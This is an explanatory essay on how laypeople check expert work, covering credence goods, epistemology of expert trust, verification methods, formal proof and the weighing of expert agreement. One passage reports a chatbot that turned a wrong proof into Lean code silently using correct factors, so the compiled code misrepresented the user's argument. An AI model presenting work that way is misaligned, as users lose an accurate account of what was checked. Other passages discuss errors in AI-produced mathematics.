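# How clients check expert work they cannot judge themselves

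## What a client can and cannot see in expert work

A client is a person or body that commissions expert work, such as a doctor's diagnosis, a lawyer's opinion or an engineer's calculation, and then has to decide whether to accept and pay for it. Clients hire experts because they lack the knowledge to do the work, and the same lack makes it hard for them to judge the result. Economists treat this as a problem of markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether a layperson (whom they often call a "novice") can have good grounds for trusting an expert at all. Peer experts, who work in the same field, can examine the work directly, but the client mostly can't.

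A dentist may tell a patient at a routine check-up that a back tooth needs filling. Before she agrees, she knows that the tooth doesn't hurt, that there is a licence on the wall, what the filling will cost, and how patiently the dentist answers her questions. He may show her a grey patch on the X-ray, but she doesn't know what a patch of that size means. During the treatment she feels the injection, hears the drill and knows how long the work takes. Afterwards she can tell whether her bite feels right, whether the tooth aches, and what the bill came to. She can never observe how far the decay had gone, how well the dentist cleaned the cavity before he closed it, or what would have happened if he had left the tooth alone, and the drilling has removed most of the evidence.

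Clients can learn less than they might hope from how things turn out after the work is done. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, points out that a wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache does not prove that the dentist missed something. A good result does not prove that the work was needed, since new brake shoes work just as well when the old ones had years left in them, and a patient gets along fine after losing a healthy appendix.

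### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) first distinguished search qualities from experience qualities. A buyer can judge search qualities, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before the purchase, but learns experience qualities, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, only afterward. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added a third class, credence goods, whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot establish even after receiving them.

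Economics teacher Geoff Riley's *Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (2026) uses a haircut as its example of an experience good, since the customer can judge the result in the mirror. A restaurant meal is mostly an experience good too. A car repair is a standard example of a credence good. I think a legal opinion is an even clearer one, because the client can at least see whether a car starts. The client who reads an opinion can see that it is long, answers the question and arrived on time. Whether it states the law correctly may never be tested, and even if it is, a client can lose the case after getting sound advice.

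Nelson's term *qualities* is worth keeping because a single purchase usually has qualities of every kind. A buyer can see the price of tuna on the shelf and learn its taste by eating it, but eating it won't reveal whether the fishermen used dolphin-friendly methods.

The tuna example also shows that the term "credence good" is ambiguous. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two lines of research that both start from Darby and Karni. In one, consumers know what they want (organic food, low-emission electricity) but cannot observe whether they got it. In the other, which the paper follows, consumers observe how well off the service left them but don't know which service they needed. The dental patient has both problems, because she doesn't know whether she needed a filling and can't see whether the one she got is well made.

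### Undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging

The second line of research has produced standard terms for what can go wrong. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) explains them using a car whose cooler has broken. Sometimes the car needs a new cooler, and sometimes a new gasket (a cheap seal) is enough.

- *Undertreatment* means doing too little for the client's need. The mechanic replaces only the gasket, the cooler holds for some days, and then it starts to leak again. The client has paid for work with almost no benefit.
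- *Overtreatment* means doing more than the need requires. The mechanic fits a new cooler where a gasket would have solved the problem. The client gets a working car, but the extra benefit is smaller than the extra cost.
- *Overcharging* means billing for more than was done: a new gasket in the car and a new cooler on the invoice. In the short run this only moves money from client to mechanic. In the long run it does wider damage, if people who fear it put off repairs or collect opinion after opinion.

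Leaving the bill aside, there are four combinations of need and repair.

| The car needs | The mechanic fits | What the owner notices |
|---|---|---|
| a gasket | a gasket | the car runs |
| a gasket | a cooler | the car runs |
| a cooler | a gasket | the leak returns, perhaps after some days |
| a cooler | a cooler | the car runs |

Three of the four cases look the same to the driver. If his car runs and the invoice lists a new cooler, he may have needed a cooler and got one, needed a gasket and got a cooler, or got a gasket and paid for a cooler. For the first few days, he may also have had the wrong repair, with a leak that hasn't come back yet.

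In practice even the leak is only a clue, since good repairs sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes hold. In Emons's model, a product in good condition works with probability $q_h$ and one in bad condition with a lower probability $q_l$, and neither figure is 0 or 1. Suppose the figures are 0.95 and 0.60. A failure is then eight times as likely from a product in bad condition as from one in good condition (0.40 against 0.05). A success is only about 1.6 times as likely from the good one, so it is weak evidence that the product is in good condition. The client cannot detect overtreatment from the outcome, however long they watch the product run, because a sound product that was "repaired" needlessly works with probability $q_h$, and so does a faulty product after a proper repair.

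Some clients can at least see which service the expert performed, which economists call verifiability. Emons assumes it for dentistry, because the patient sits through the drilling, whether or not it is necessary, while a customer who leaves his car at the garage for the day cannot tell whether anybody worked on it. I think dental patients can tell that the dentist drilled but are less able to check the details. A patient with a numb jaw can't tell how many surfaces of the tooth the dentist filled, and that may well affect the price. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the familiar advice that car owners should ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part is a sign that the mechanic changed something, but it helps the owner judge whether the change was needed only if he can read the wear on it.

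### Can a layperson tell a doctor from a pretender?

Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1927) raises a more radical version of the problem, which concerns the choice of expert as well as the work. Socrates asks whether a man who is not a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Critias has defined temperance as knowing what one knows and what one does not, and Socrates supposes that somebody has only this general knowledge. Such a person might recognise that another man has knowledge of some sort, but not that it is knowledge of medicine, because medicine differs from other sciences in its subject, health and disease. To test the doctor, he would have to look at cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor's words are true and his acts right, which requires medical knowledge. Socrates concludes that the examiner must be a doctor too, and that a person can pick out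 only "one's fellow-artist, as craftsmen usually can".

If the argument holds, only peers can check experts, and a client who picks a dentist is guessing.

The philosopher John Hardwig came to a similar view from the layperson's side. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he starts by saying that he believes a great many things for which he has no evidence, because nobody has the time or the intellect to gather it all. He thinks it is better to depend on people who know more, because a person who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested, and therefore irrational beliefs" (quoted in Almassi 2007, *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*). But he also holds that this dependence is blind. In a 1991 paper, he first calls such trust "at least partially blind" and then drops the qualification.

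Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks "blind" is too strong. He grants most of Hardwig's premises. The layperson usually lacks some or all of the expert's premises, can't easily judge how well they support the conclusion, and doesn't know the objections that might defeat it. But the layperson may still have other reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. In one of Goldman's examples, you sit in a parked car with your eyes shut and believe a man nearby who is calling out the make and colour of passing cars. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. You no longer have grounds for believing him, even though you have learned nothing about the cars he described.

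Almassi makes the same objection to Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence, since Hardwig means evidence about the matter itself and his critics also include evidence about the speaker. Goldman claims only that R\* reasons are possible, not that they are always available or easy to get, and he discusses five kinds of evidence that might supply them. I find this convincing, but it gives the client reasons only about the dentist, and the filling is still as hard to judge as before.

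### Esoteric and exoteric statements

A different distinction of Goldman's is more useful for the work itself. *Esoteric* statements belong to the field of expertise, and a layperson cannot establish from personal knowledge whether they are true. *Exoteric* statements are ones whose truth a layperson may be able to establish, at the time or later. A statement can be esoteric because the client doesn't understand the words ("distal caries into dentine on the upper left six"), or because she understands them but has no means of checking ("there's a hole at the back of that tooth"). Plain language solves only the first problem, and a patient who has had everything explained to her in simple terms can easily mistake understanding a statement for being able to check it.

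Goldman answers Socrates by arguing that a statement is esoteric only relative to a position, and that positions change. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, which was esoteric for ordinary people in the year 2000. On the day itself, anyone in the street in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. Repairs work the same way. Before the work, only the mechanic knows that a given treatment will get the air-conditioning going again, but afterwards the owner can feel the cold air. Laypeople can therefore follow up some of a doctor's words and acts by waiting, even without the medical art.

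The economists' table shows a gap in the repair case. Goldman's test applies to statements of the form "if you apply treatment X to system Y, it will return to proper functioning". The overtreating mechanic makes true statements of this form. He says that a new cooler will stop the leak, he fits one, and the leak stops. He could do this for thirty years and build up a perfect record. The statement that would expose him is "a gasket would have done", and it does not become exoteric with time, because nobody tried the gasket. Goldman adds in a parenthesis that the system should recover faster than untreated systems do. This condition is harder to meet than it looks, because it requires a comparison that a client with one car, or one tooth, cannot make.

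### Four questions

Clients tend to ask whether they can "trust" an expert, and the word covers at least four questions.

Goldman's account of an expert is a useful standard for competence. He describes an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to apply them to new problems. He distinguishes this from a reputation for expertise, which a person can have without being an expert.

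*Is this person honest?* A skilled dentist may recommend an unnecessary filling because he has had few patients that month. Goldman notes that interests can also bias the judgement of a sincere expert. So even if a client has concluded that the dentist isn't lying, his income may still have influenced how he read the X-ray.

Knowing that a dentist is skilled and honest makes it more likely that a particular filling was done correctly, but doesn't guarantee it, because skilled and honest dentists sometimes make mistakes.

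Whether the work was needed is the hardest question to answer from outcomes, since a flawless filling can sit in a tooth that never required one. The client can help answer it, because economists define overtreatment by whether the extra benefit *to the client* exceeds the extra cost. She knows how much she minds a small risk of trouble next year, and the dentist doesn't, though she needs him to tell her how large the risk is.

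Each of the two literatures covers only some of these questions. The credence-goods models are mainly about honesty and need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer say in a footnote that experts may also differ in ability and in the unseen effort they put into a diagnosis, but set these differences aside as less specific to such markets. Goldman is mainly concerned with competence, and with a layperson who can compare two disagreeing experts, whereas a dental patient usually has only one. A mechanic who needlessly replaces a cooler through honest incompetence also leaves the same car and the same bill as one who does it for the money, so a client who discovers the overtreatment still can't tell whether the mechanic was incompetent or dishonest.

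### The client's tasks in order

Most of the steps a client can take belong to a particular stage of the job, and several come early. She first needs to identify the parts of the work that she can judge herself, now or later, and arrange to see them. A dental patient, for example, should ask for a copy of the X-ray before the drilling, because the drilling removes the decay. The client then uses evidence about the experts themselves to choose one. While she can still walk away, she settles how the expert earns his fee and who pays if the repair fails. Once the work is finished, she has to interpret the results carefully, since patients often get better for reasons unrelated to the treatment. For anything she still cannot judge, very often including whether the work was needed, she has to ask other experts, who will want to see the X-ray.

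## Finding the parts of the work a layperson can check

Some work is much easier to check than to do, and the clearest examples come from mathematics. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by hand means trying 3, 7, 11, 13 and so on, but anyone given 89 and 97 can check them by multiplying in under a minute. The gap is far greater for larger primes. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* uses the example of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair from the product is practically impossible, and internet security depends on that difficulty.

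A certificate is extra information that makes a quick check possible. For some optimisation problems, a certificate lets a phone confirm that a solution found on a big machine is the best possible. Cook notes that it is usually harder to certify that something does *not* exist, because a person who searched and found nothing may not have searched hard enough. The mechanic who says that nothing cheaper than a new cooler would have stopped the leak is claiming that no cheaper repair exists, and he has no certificate to give the customer.

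### Freivalds' test

Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) means combining every row of the first with every column of the second. For example:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose a contractor delivers a matrix $C$ that has 51 where the 50 should be. The client could redo the whole multiplication, but then she needn't have hired anyone. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a cheaper check in the 1970s. The client picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones, works out $Br$, multiplies the result by $A$, and compares it with $Cr$. If $C$ is correct, the two always agree. For the false $C$, the four possible vectors give:

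| $r$ | $Br$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | (0,0) | pass |
| (1,0) | (5,7) | (19,43) | (19,43) | pass |
| (0,1) | (6,8) | (22,50) | (22,51) | fail |
| (1,1) | (11,15) | (41,93) | (41,94) | fail |

A wrong product passes the test at most half the time, whatever the size of the matrices. Let $D = C - AB$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $d_{ij}$. Entry $i$ of $Dr$ equals $d_{ij}r_j + s$, where $s$ depends only on the other coordinates of $r$. With those fixed, the entry is $s$ if $r_j = 0$ and $s + d_{ij}$ if $r_j = 1$, and these can't both be zero. So at least one of the two equally likely values of $r_j$ reveals the error. The chance that a wrong product passes twenty independent tests is at most $1/2^{20}$, or one in 1,048,576.

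The textbook method of multiplying two matrices with $n$ rows and columns takes about $n^3$ multiplications, and each test takes about $3n^2$. When $n = 1{,}000$, the textbook method takes a billion multiplications and a test takes three million, so even twenty tests take only 6% as many multiplications as redoing the work. (On the 2-by-2 example, the test takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to redo the work.) Faster methods of multiplying narrow the gap, but how far they can narrow it is in dispute. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports on a November 2026 preprint in which OpenAI claims that no exact algorithm can bring the exponent below 2.25. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the best exponent is 2, in which case checking would have almost no advantage for very large matrices.

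The test also requires that the contractor not know the vector in advance. If he knew that the client always used (1,0), he could fill the second column with nonsense without being caught. Spot checks on a building site have the same weakness if the owner always inspects only the kitchen.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, the checker asks a series of unpredictable questions that the expert could keep answering correctly only if his claim were true. In the usual example, a woman can't tell red from green, and a friend tells her that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and brings them out again. He then says whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, he could only guess, and he would get twenty answers in a row right about once in a million attempts.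 Twenty correct answers are therefore very good evidence of a difference she can't see, though she still doesn't know which ball is red.

Computer scientists have proved that a checker with modest computing power can use this method to check claims that are probably far too hard for it to work out alone. It can check a still wider range of claims by questioning two experts who can't talk to each other. Researchers have applied the idea to dialogue and debate with AI systems. But the theorems only cover claims that have an exact mathematical form. Cross-examining a lawyer about a contract may well help a client, but no theorem gives the odds that a bad lawyer will slip up.

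### Formal proof and the 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians write proofs for their peers and leave out steps that a peer can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes every definition and step in a programming language such as Lean, and software checks that each step follows by fixed rules. Somebody who relies on the result doesn't have to follow the proof, but a person still has to read the formal statement and judge whether it expresses the intended claim.

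It is easy to get the formal statement wrong. Suppose a client wants proof that a program sorts lists, and the formal statement is "the output is in ascending order". A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input, and checking the proof would not reveal that omission.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased AI model. The company said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was supplying Lean versions of many of the proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. For some results that check should be quick. The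 formal statement for one 199-page paper on the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced, is nine lines long and uses a standard library's definition of the function.

Errors soon turned up in the unformalized part. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after one day because of a sign error, which broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's late-November overview, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), credits outside experts. More errors could spread in the same way. Leech and colleagues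 point out that the release's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, both unconfirmed at the time.

The November overview still mentions only three withdrawals, but that is less reassuring because the papers are hard to read. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his specialty, and found seven relevant; only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries mainly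 about the more than half that lack a Lean check.

The written paper may be wrong even when the Lean proof is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof of a true theorem, that $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because it equals −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0)$ is 1. They asked the chatbot to turn the argument into Lean, and it returned code that compiled but used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. A user who knew only that the code had compiled would have concluded that his own argument was sound.

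Bastounis and colleagues found such mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, announced in September. For example, one estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Someone who only needs the theorem can therefore rely on the formal proof, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step separately.

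The paper's statement of the matrix multiplication result covers calculations that use division, but the statement proved in Lean covers only those without it, as the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains. Two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the paper contains an intermediate result that may settle a question open since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* says OpenAI had not announced this result and that the formal proof doesn't fully cover it.

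OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. They checked that the Lean formalisation, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and on 10 November they said they were satisfied. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They therefore accepted a result without fully understanding the argument for it, as clients routinely do. Formal proof reduces how much experts have to read, but a layperson still needs them to judge whether the formal statement is the right one.

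Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that the AI company Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which calculations are hard, passed three independently written checkers. Using three checkers protects well against a bug in one of them, but all three would pass a correct proof of the wrong statement.

Some faults lie outside the statement. When OpenAI published an earlier set of results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper credit. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems from a website of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The site's owner replied that "open" on his list meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed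 (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Checking the ten solutions line by line would not have revealed that the problems had already been solved.

### Is checking easier than doing in everyday work?

Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who research how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far the mathematical examples generalise. They want to know whether people could safely delegate research to AI systems, but much of their argument is about ordinary delegation.

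Christiano holds that verification is much easier than generation in almost every domain. It's easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to tell that a quantum computer works than to build it. He thinks the same goes for software, at least if the buyer can try it out, ask for clear explanations and insist on good tests. These examples are plausible, but several are about peers, and a mediocre computer scientist who recognises a brilliant idea still knows far more computer science than most clients.

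Wentworth replies that in most fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask and what to pay attention to. A client without that knowledge checks whether a program runs, but doesn't think to ask whether another programmer could modify it. Writing down exactly what the program should do can also take as much work as writing it. And the maker needs only one version that works, while a checker may have to deal with anything that anyone could submit. For example, anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will stop.

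Christiano answers that a client can reject whatever he cannot confirm, so he doesn't have to judge everything. If he asked for a pile of sand over six inches tall and can't tell whether the one he got is tall enough, he can ask for a taller pile. If he can't tell whether a program will ever stop, he can ask for a simpler one. A security hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out, even if it was very hard to find.

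This is a good answer when the client knows he is unsure. It helps much less when a flaw has fooled him, because he then sees no need to reject anything. Wentworth adds that people mostly don't notice such cases, so recalling few of them is weak evidence that they are rare. Peers miss flaws too. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years before one of them found the gap.

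Rejecting work that can't be checked can also do harm. A dental patient who turned down every filling whose need she couldn't confirm would avoid all the unnecessary ones, but she would also lose some teeth. The rule works best where the expert can supply a version that is easier to check, as with the sand. Even when work is easier to check than to do, checking it may still be too hard for a layperson. An engineer may need a day to check a calculation that took a colleague a month, and the client may be unable to check it even in a year.

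### Four jobs

A shopkeeper who pays a developer to speed up a slow app is in the position Christiano describes. She can't write code, but she can time how long the app takes to open before and after the work. Wentworth would ask which phone she used. She may have tested the app on a new one, over the office wifi, with forty products in the catalogue. Or the developer may have sped up the app by storing prices on the phone, so that customers now see last week's prices. She can confirm either problem in minutes, but only if she or someone she knows thinks of it.

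Millions of people who couldn't have designed any part of the spacecraft knew in July 1969 that Apollo 11 had landed and its crew had come home. But the people paying for the mission needed to know beforehand whether the design was safe, while they could still reject it. Even a successful landing doesn't prove the design was safe, since a dangerous design can succeed by luck. Engineers can get some of the evidence earlier through staged tests. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lander close to the moon's surface and back up.

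Wentworth's case is strongest for a secure system. "Nobody can break in" is a claim about every possible attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A year with no sign of a break-in might mean that the system is secure, that nobody tried, or that somebody copied the customer list without leaving a trace. Christiano is right that a client can easily confirm a break-in when a hired tester shows her a copy of her customer list. But if the tester finds no way in, the client still doesn't know whether someone else could. She probably couldn't use computers at all if she rejected every system she couldn't confirm was secure, but she can ask for a design with less to check, such as a website where customers can post plain text but not their own web code.

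A client can read her will and confirm that it leaves the house to her sister and spells the sister's name correctly. Whether the will works is very hard for her to test, because she won't be alive when it takes effect. If she lives in England and asks her sister to witness her signature, the gift to the sister fails, and she couldn't tell this from the wording. Once another lawyer mentions the rule, she can look it up and find a different witness. A simpler will might not have helped, since a one-page will needs witnesses too.

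In all four jobs, with the partial exception of the lander, the client can quickly confirm a fault once somebody has pointed it out. But she can't establish alone that there are no others. People still outsource such work successfully every day, largely because standards and peer control catch many faults before the work reaches the client.

### A sorting procedure

Most jobs include parts the client can check and parts she can't, so it makes sense to sort the parts individually. Before the work starts, the client lists the results she is paying for and asks the same questions about each one.

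1. *Can she specify it?* She should be able to write down what would count as failure, in words that the expert accepts. "Make the app faster" won't do, but "it opens within two seconds on a five-year-old phone" will.
2. *Can she observe it in time?* The result has to show while she can still refuse the work, have it redone or limit the damage.
3. *Can she attribute it to the work?* The app may be faster because the hosting company replaced a server that week. She needs a comparison, such as the old version running next to the new one.

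| Part of the job | Specify? | Observe in time? | Attribute to the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app opens within two seconds | yes | yes | yes, if the old version still runs |
| The app keeps customer data safe | partly | no | no |
| The lander brings its crew home | yes | no, only after launch | yes |
| The will names the right people | yes | yes | yes |
| The will takes effect as written | yes | no | partly, since relatives may contest it |
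| The filling feels level when she bites | yes | yes | yes |
| The tooth needed a filling | partly | no | no |

The client can check the rows with a "yes" in every column herself, and there is little reason to pay somebody else to do it. She can sometimes fix a "no" by asking for a trial run before launch, keeping the old version of the app, or having somebody who knows the field help her write the specification, preferably not the person who will do the work. Where a "no" remains, she can at least write that part down as a question for another expert while the evidence still exists. A busy lawyer can answer "Is the will all right?" with a nod, so it is better to ask "Does anyone who witnessed this will also inherit under it?", because she can check the answer against the signatures.

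## Choosing between experts and testing them

Suppose the dental patient takes her X-ray to a second dentist, who looks at the same grey patch and tells her to leave the tooth alone. She can't read the X-ray herself, so she has to decide which dentist to believe. Goldman's five kinds of evidence are meant for such disagreements: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from people who know the field, the experts' interests, and their track records. An incompetent or dishonest expert can imitate all of them, though some are harder to imitate than others.

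### Arguments

An argument can help a layperson in two ways. In the first, which Goldman calls *direct argumentative justification*, she gains good reason to believe the premises and to think they support the conclusion. The second dentist might show her an X-ray from five years ago with a patch the same size as the current one. She can compare the two pictures, but she also needs to know that a patch that hasn't grown in five years rarely needs a filling. She has only his word for that, and the first dentist may well deny it.

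In *indirect argumentative justification*, the client draws a conclusion about the arguers. Suppose the second dentist answers every point the first one makes, while the first never deals with the old X-ray. The client can't tell whether the answers are good, but greater knowledge would explain the pattern, so she infers that the second dentist probably knows more and is therefore more likely to be right. Goldman also counts quick, smooth replies as a sign of knowledge, but a much weaker one, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too.

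The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that even the stronger sign is nearly useless, because a well-prepared debater has a convincing reply to everything and will outshine any genuine expert who isn't also good at debating. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, agrees, and adds that counting only *good* objections and *correct* replies would solve the problem, but only an expert could tell which those are. Both are probably right about live debate. The patient can do a little better by sending the first dentist the point about the old X-ray in writing and giving him a week to answer. This removes the advantage of being able to answer quickly, though a dishonest dentist who writes well can still send a convincing reply.

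Many frauds contradict popular beliefs, for example by selling a secret that "doctors don't want you to know". Some people look for an expert who corrects popular misconceptions because they think a fraud would tell customers what they already believe, but this test doesn't reliably rule out frauds.

Technical detail can make a poor argument more convincing. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation that was either good or circular, meaning that it only restated the finding. They added a remark about the brain that explained nothing to some explanations of each kind. One finding was that people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, and the version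 with the brain remark attributed this to circuits in the frontal lobe. Laypeople and students taking a neuroscience course found the circular explanations more satisfying with the brain remark, but experts did not.

The result has held up for written neuroscience but not for brain images. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, found the effect again, but brain images added nothing to it. Michael and colleagues (2013) had already reported in *On the (Non)Persuasive Power of a Brain Image* that such images do little or nothing to persuade readers. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that readers also preferred explanations in other sciences when they contained irrelevant details from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation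 of something biological. The readers in these studies had nothing at stake, so the results don't show how much a sentence about enamel chemistry would sway a patient who has to pay for the filling. The students' results do suggest that one course in a subject gives little protection against the effect.

### Agreement of other experts

The patient could ask more dentists. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they reached it. Suppose each expert answers a yes/no question correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and the client starts out thinking yes and no equally likely. After one expert says yes, the probability of yes is 70%. If three independent experts all say yes, it is

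$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}=\frac{0.343}{0.370}\approx 0.93$$

If the second and third experts copy the first, they agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so the probability that he is right stays at 70%. Real experts are often somewhere between copying and full independence. Suppose each of the other two copies the first expert half the time and otherwise decides independently. Each then agrees with a correct first answer with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.7=0.85$ and with a wrong one with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.3=0.65$. The odds that the first answer is right start at 7 to 3, and each agreement multiplies them by only 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3.

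| How the second and third experts reached the same answer | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| both copied the first | 70% |
| each copied half the time | 80% |
| both judged independently | 93% |

Goldman derives the general rule from Bayes' theorem. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts' belief in a hypothesis $H$. The second expert's belief adds support only if

$$P(Y\mid X,\,H) > P(Y\mid X,\,\text{not-}H)$$

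A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the two probabilities are equal, Goldman calls him a *non-discriminating reflector*, and his agreement adds no evidence, even if he agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time. In an example from Alexandra (2014), Charles hears a claim from Andrew and then from Bob, who believes it only because Andrew told him. If hearing it from Bob makes Charles more confident, he has counted the same evidence twice.

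Relying on the majority can therefore be a mistake. Suppose five dentists are each right 70% of the time, and three say "fill" while two say "leave it". If all five judged independently, the odds favour filling by 7 to 3. If two of the three copied the third, the odds are 7 to 3 for leaving the tooth alone. Copying can even make a group less reliable than its members, a possibility that *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* examines. Suppose a group of five has a leader who is right 60% of the time, two members who always vote with him, and two others who are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right 60% of the time, but the average member is right 68%.

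A client rarely knows whether one expert copied another. Goldman says she can have reason to count the second opinion if the second expert reached it by a separate route, such as his own experiment, or if he listened to the first expert's reasons and looked hard for flaws in them. Goldman rejects the suggestion that she assume independence until she learns otherwise, because people in the same field so often learned from the same teachers. An easier test, from *Belief dependence* (Barnett 2019), is whether one should have expected the experts to agree before hearing their conclusion. If the patient could have predicted with certainty that the dentist's business partner would back him, the partner's opinion adds no evidence to the dentist's.

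### Coady's objection

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general. He says that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples, such as a guru with slavish followers and a rumour that many people repeat, are unconvincing. He ends with a qualified defence of "going by the numbers".

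A follower can supply evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose the patient thinks it equally likely that a dentist is right 90% of the time or only 50%, which averages 70%. She then learns that a nurse, who can't read X-rays, always goes to him with her own teeth and accepts whatever he says. If nurses in her position pick a good dentist with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, there is now an 80% chance that he is good, and the chance that he is right about the patient's tooth rises from 70% to 82%. A second nurse who chose him independently raises it to 88%, even though neither nurse has an opinion of her own about the tooth.

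Goldman's inequality gives the right answer in this example, because the nurses follow good dentists more often and good dentists are more often right. A nurse's agreement can therefore be evidence even if she just repeats what the dentist says. The agreement of a guru's followers would also be evidence if they had picked him from many gurus for being right, but not if they had grown up in his household.

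Coady also draws on economists' work on information cascades, which shows how agreement among many sensible people can provide very little information. Suppose forty dentists, each right 70% of the time, announce their opinions one after another. The first two say "fill". The third would say "leave it" on his own judgment, but he counts two opinions against his one and sensibly says "fill" as well. Every dentist after him is in the same position, so all forty agree, but only the first two opinions tell the patient anything. She can prevent this by asking for the second dentist's opinion before she tells him about the first.

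### Credentials and ratings

A licence or a degree summarises earlier judgements by other experts. Goldman treats it as a form of agreement because the examiners were satisfied that the candidate had mastered the methods and knew the facts they consider fundamental to the field. A layperson can usually check a licence in a public register in a few minutes, which rules out people who made one up.

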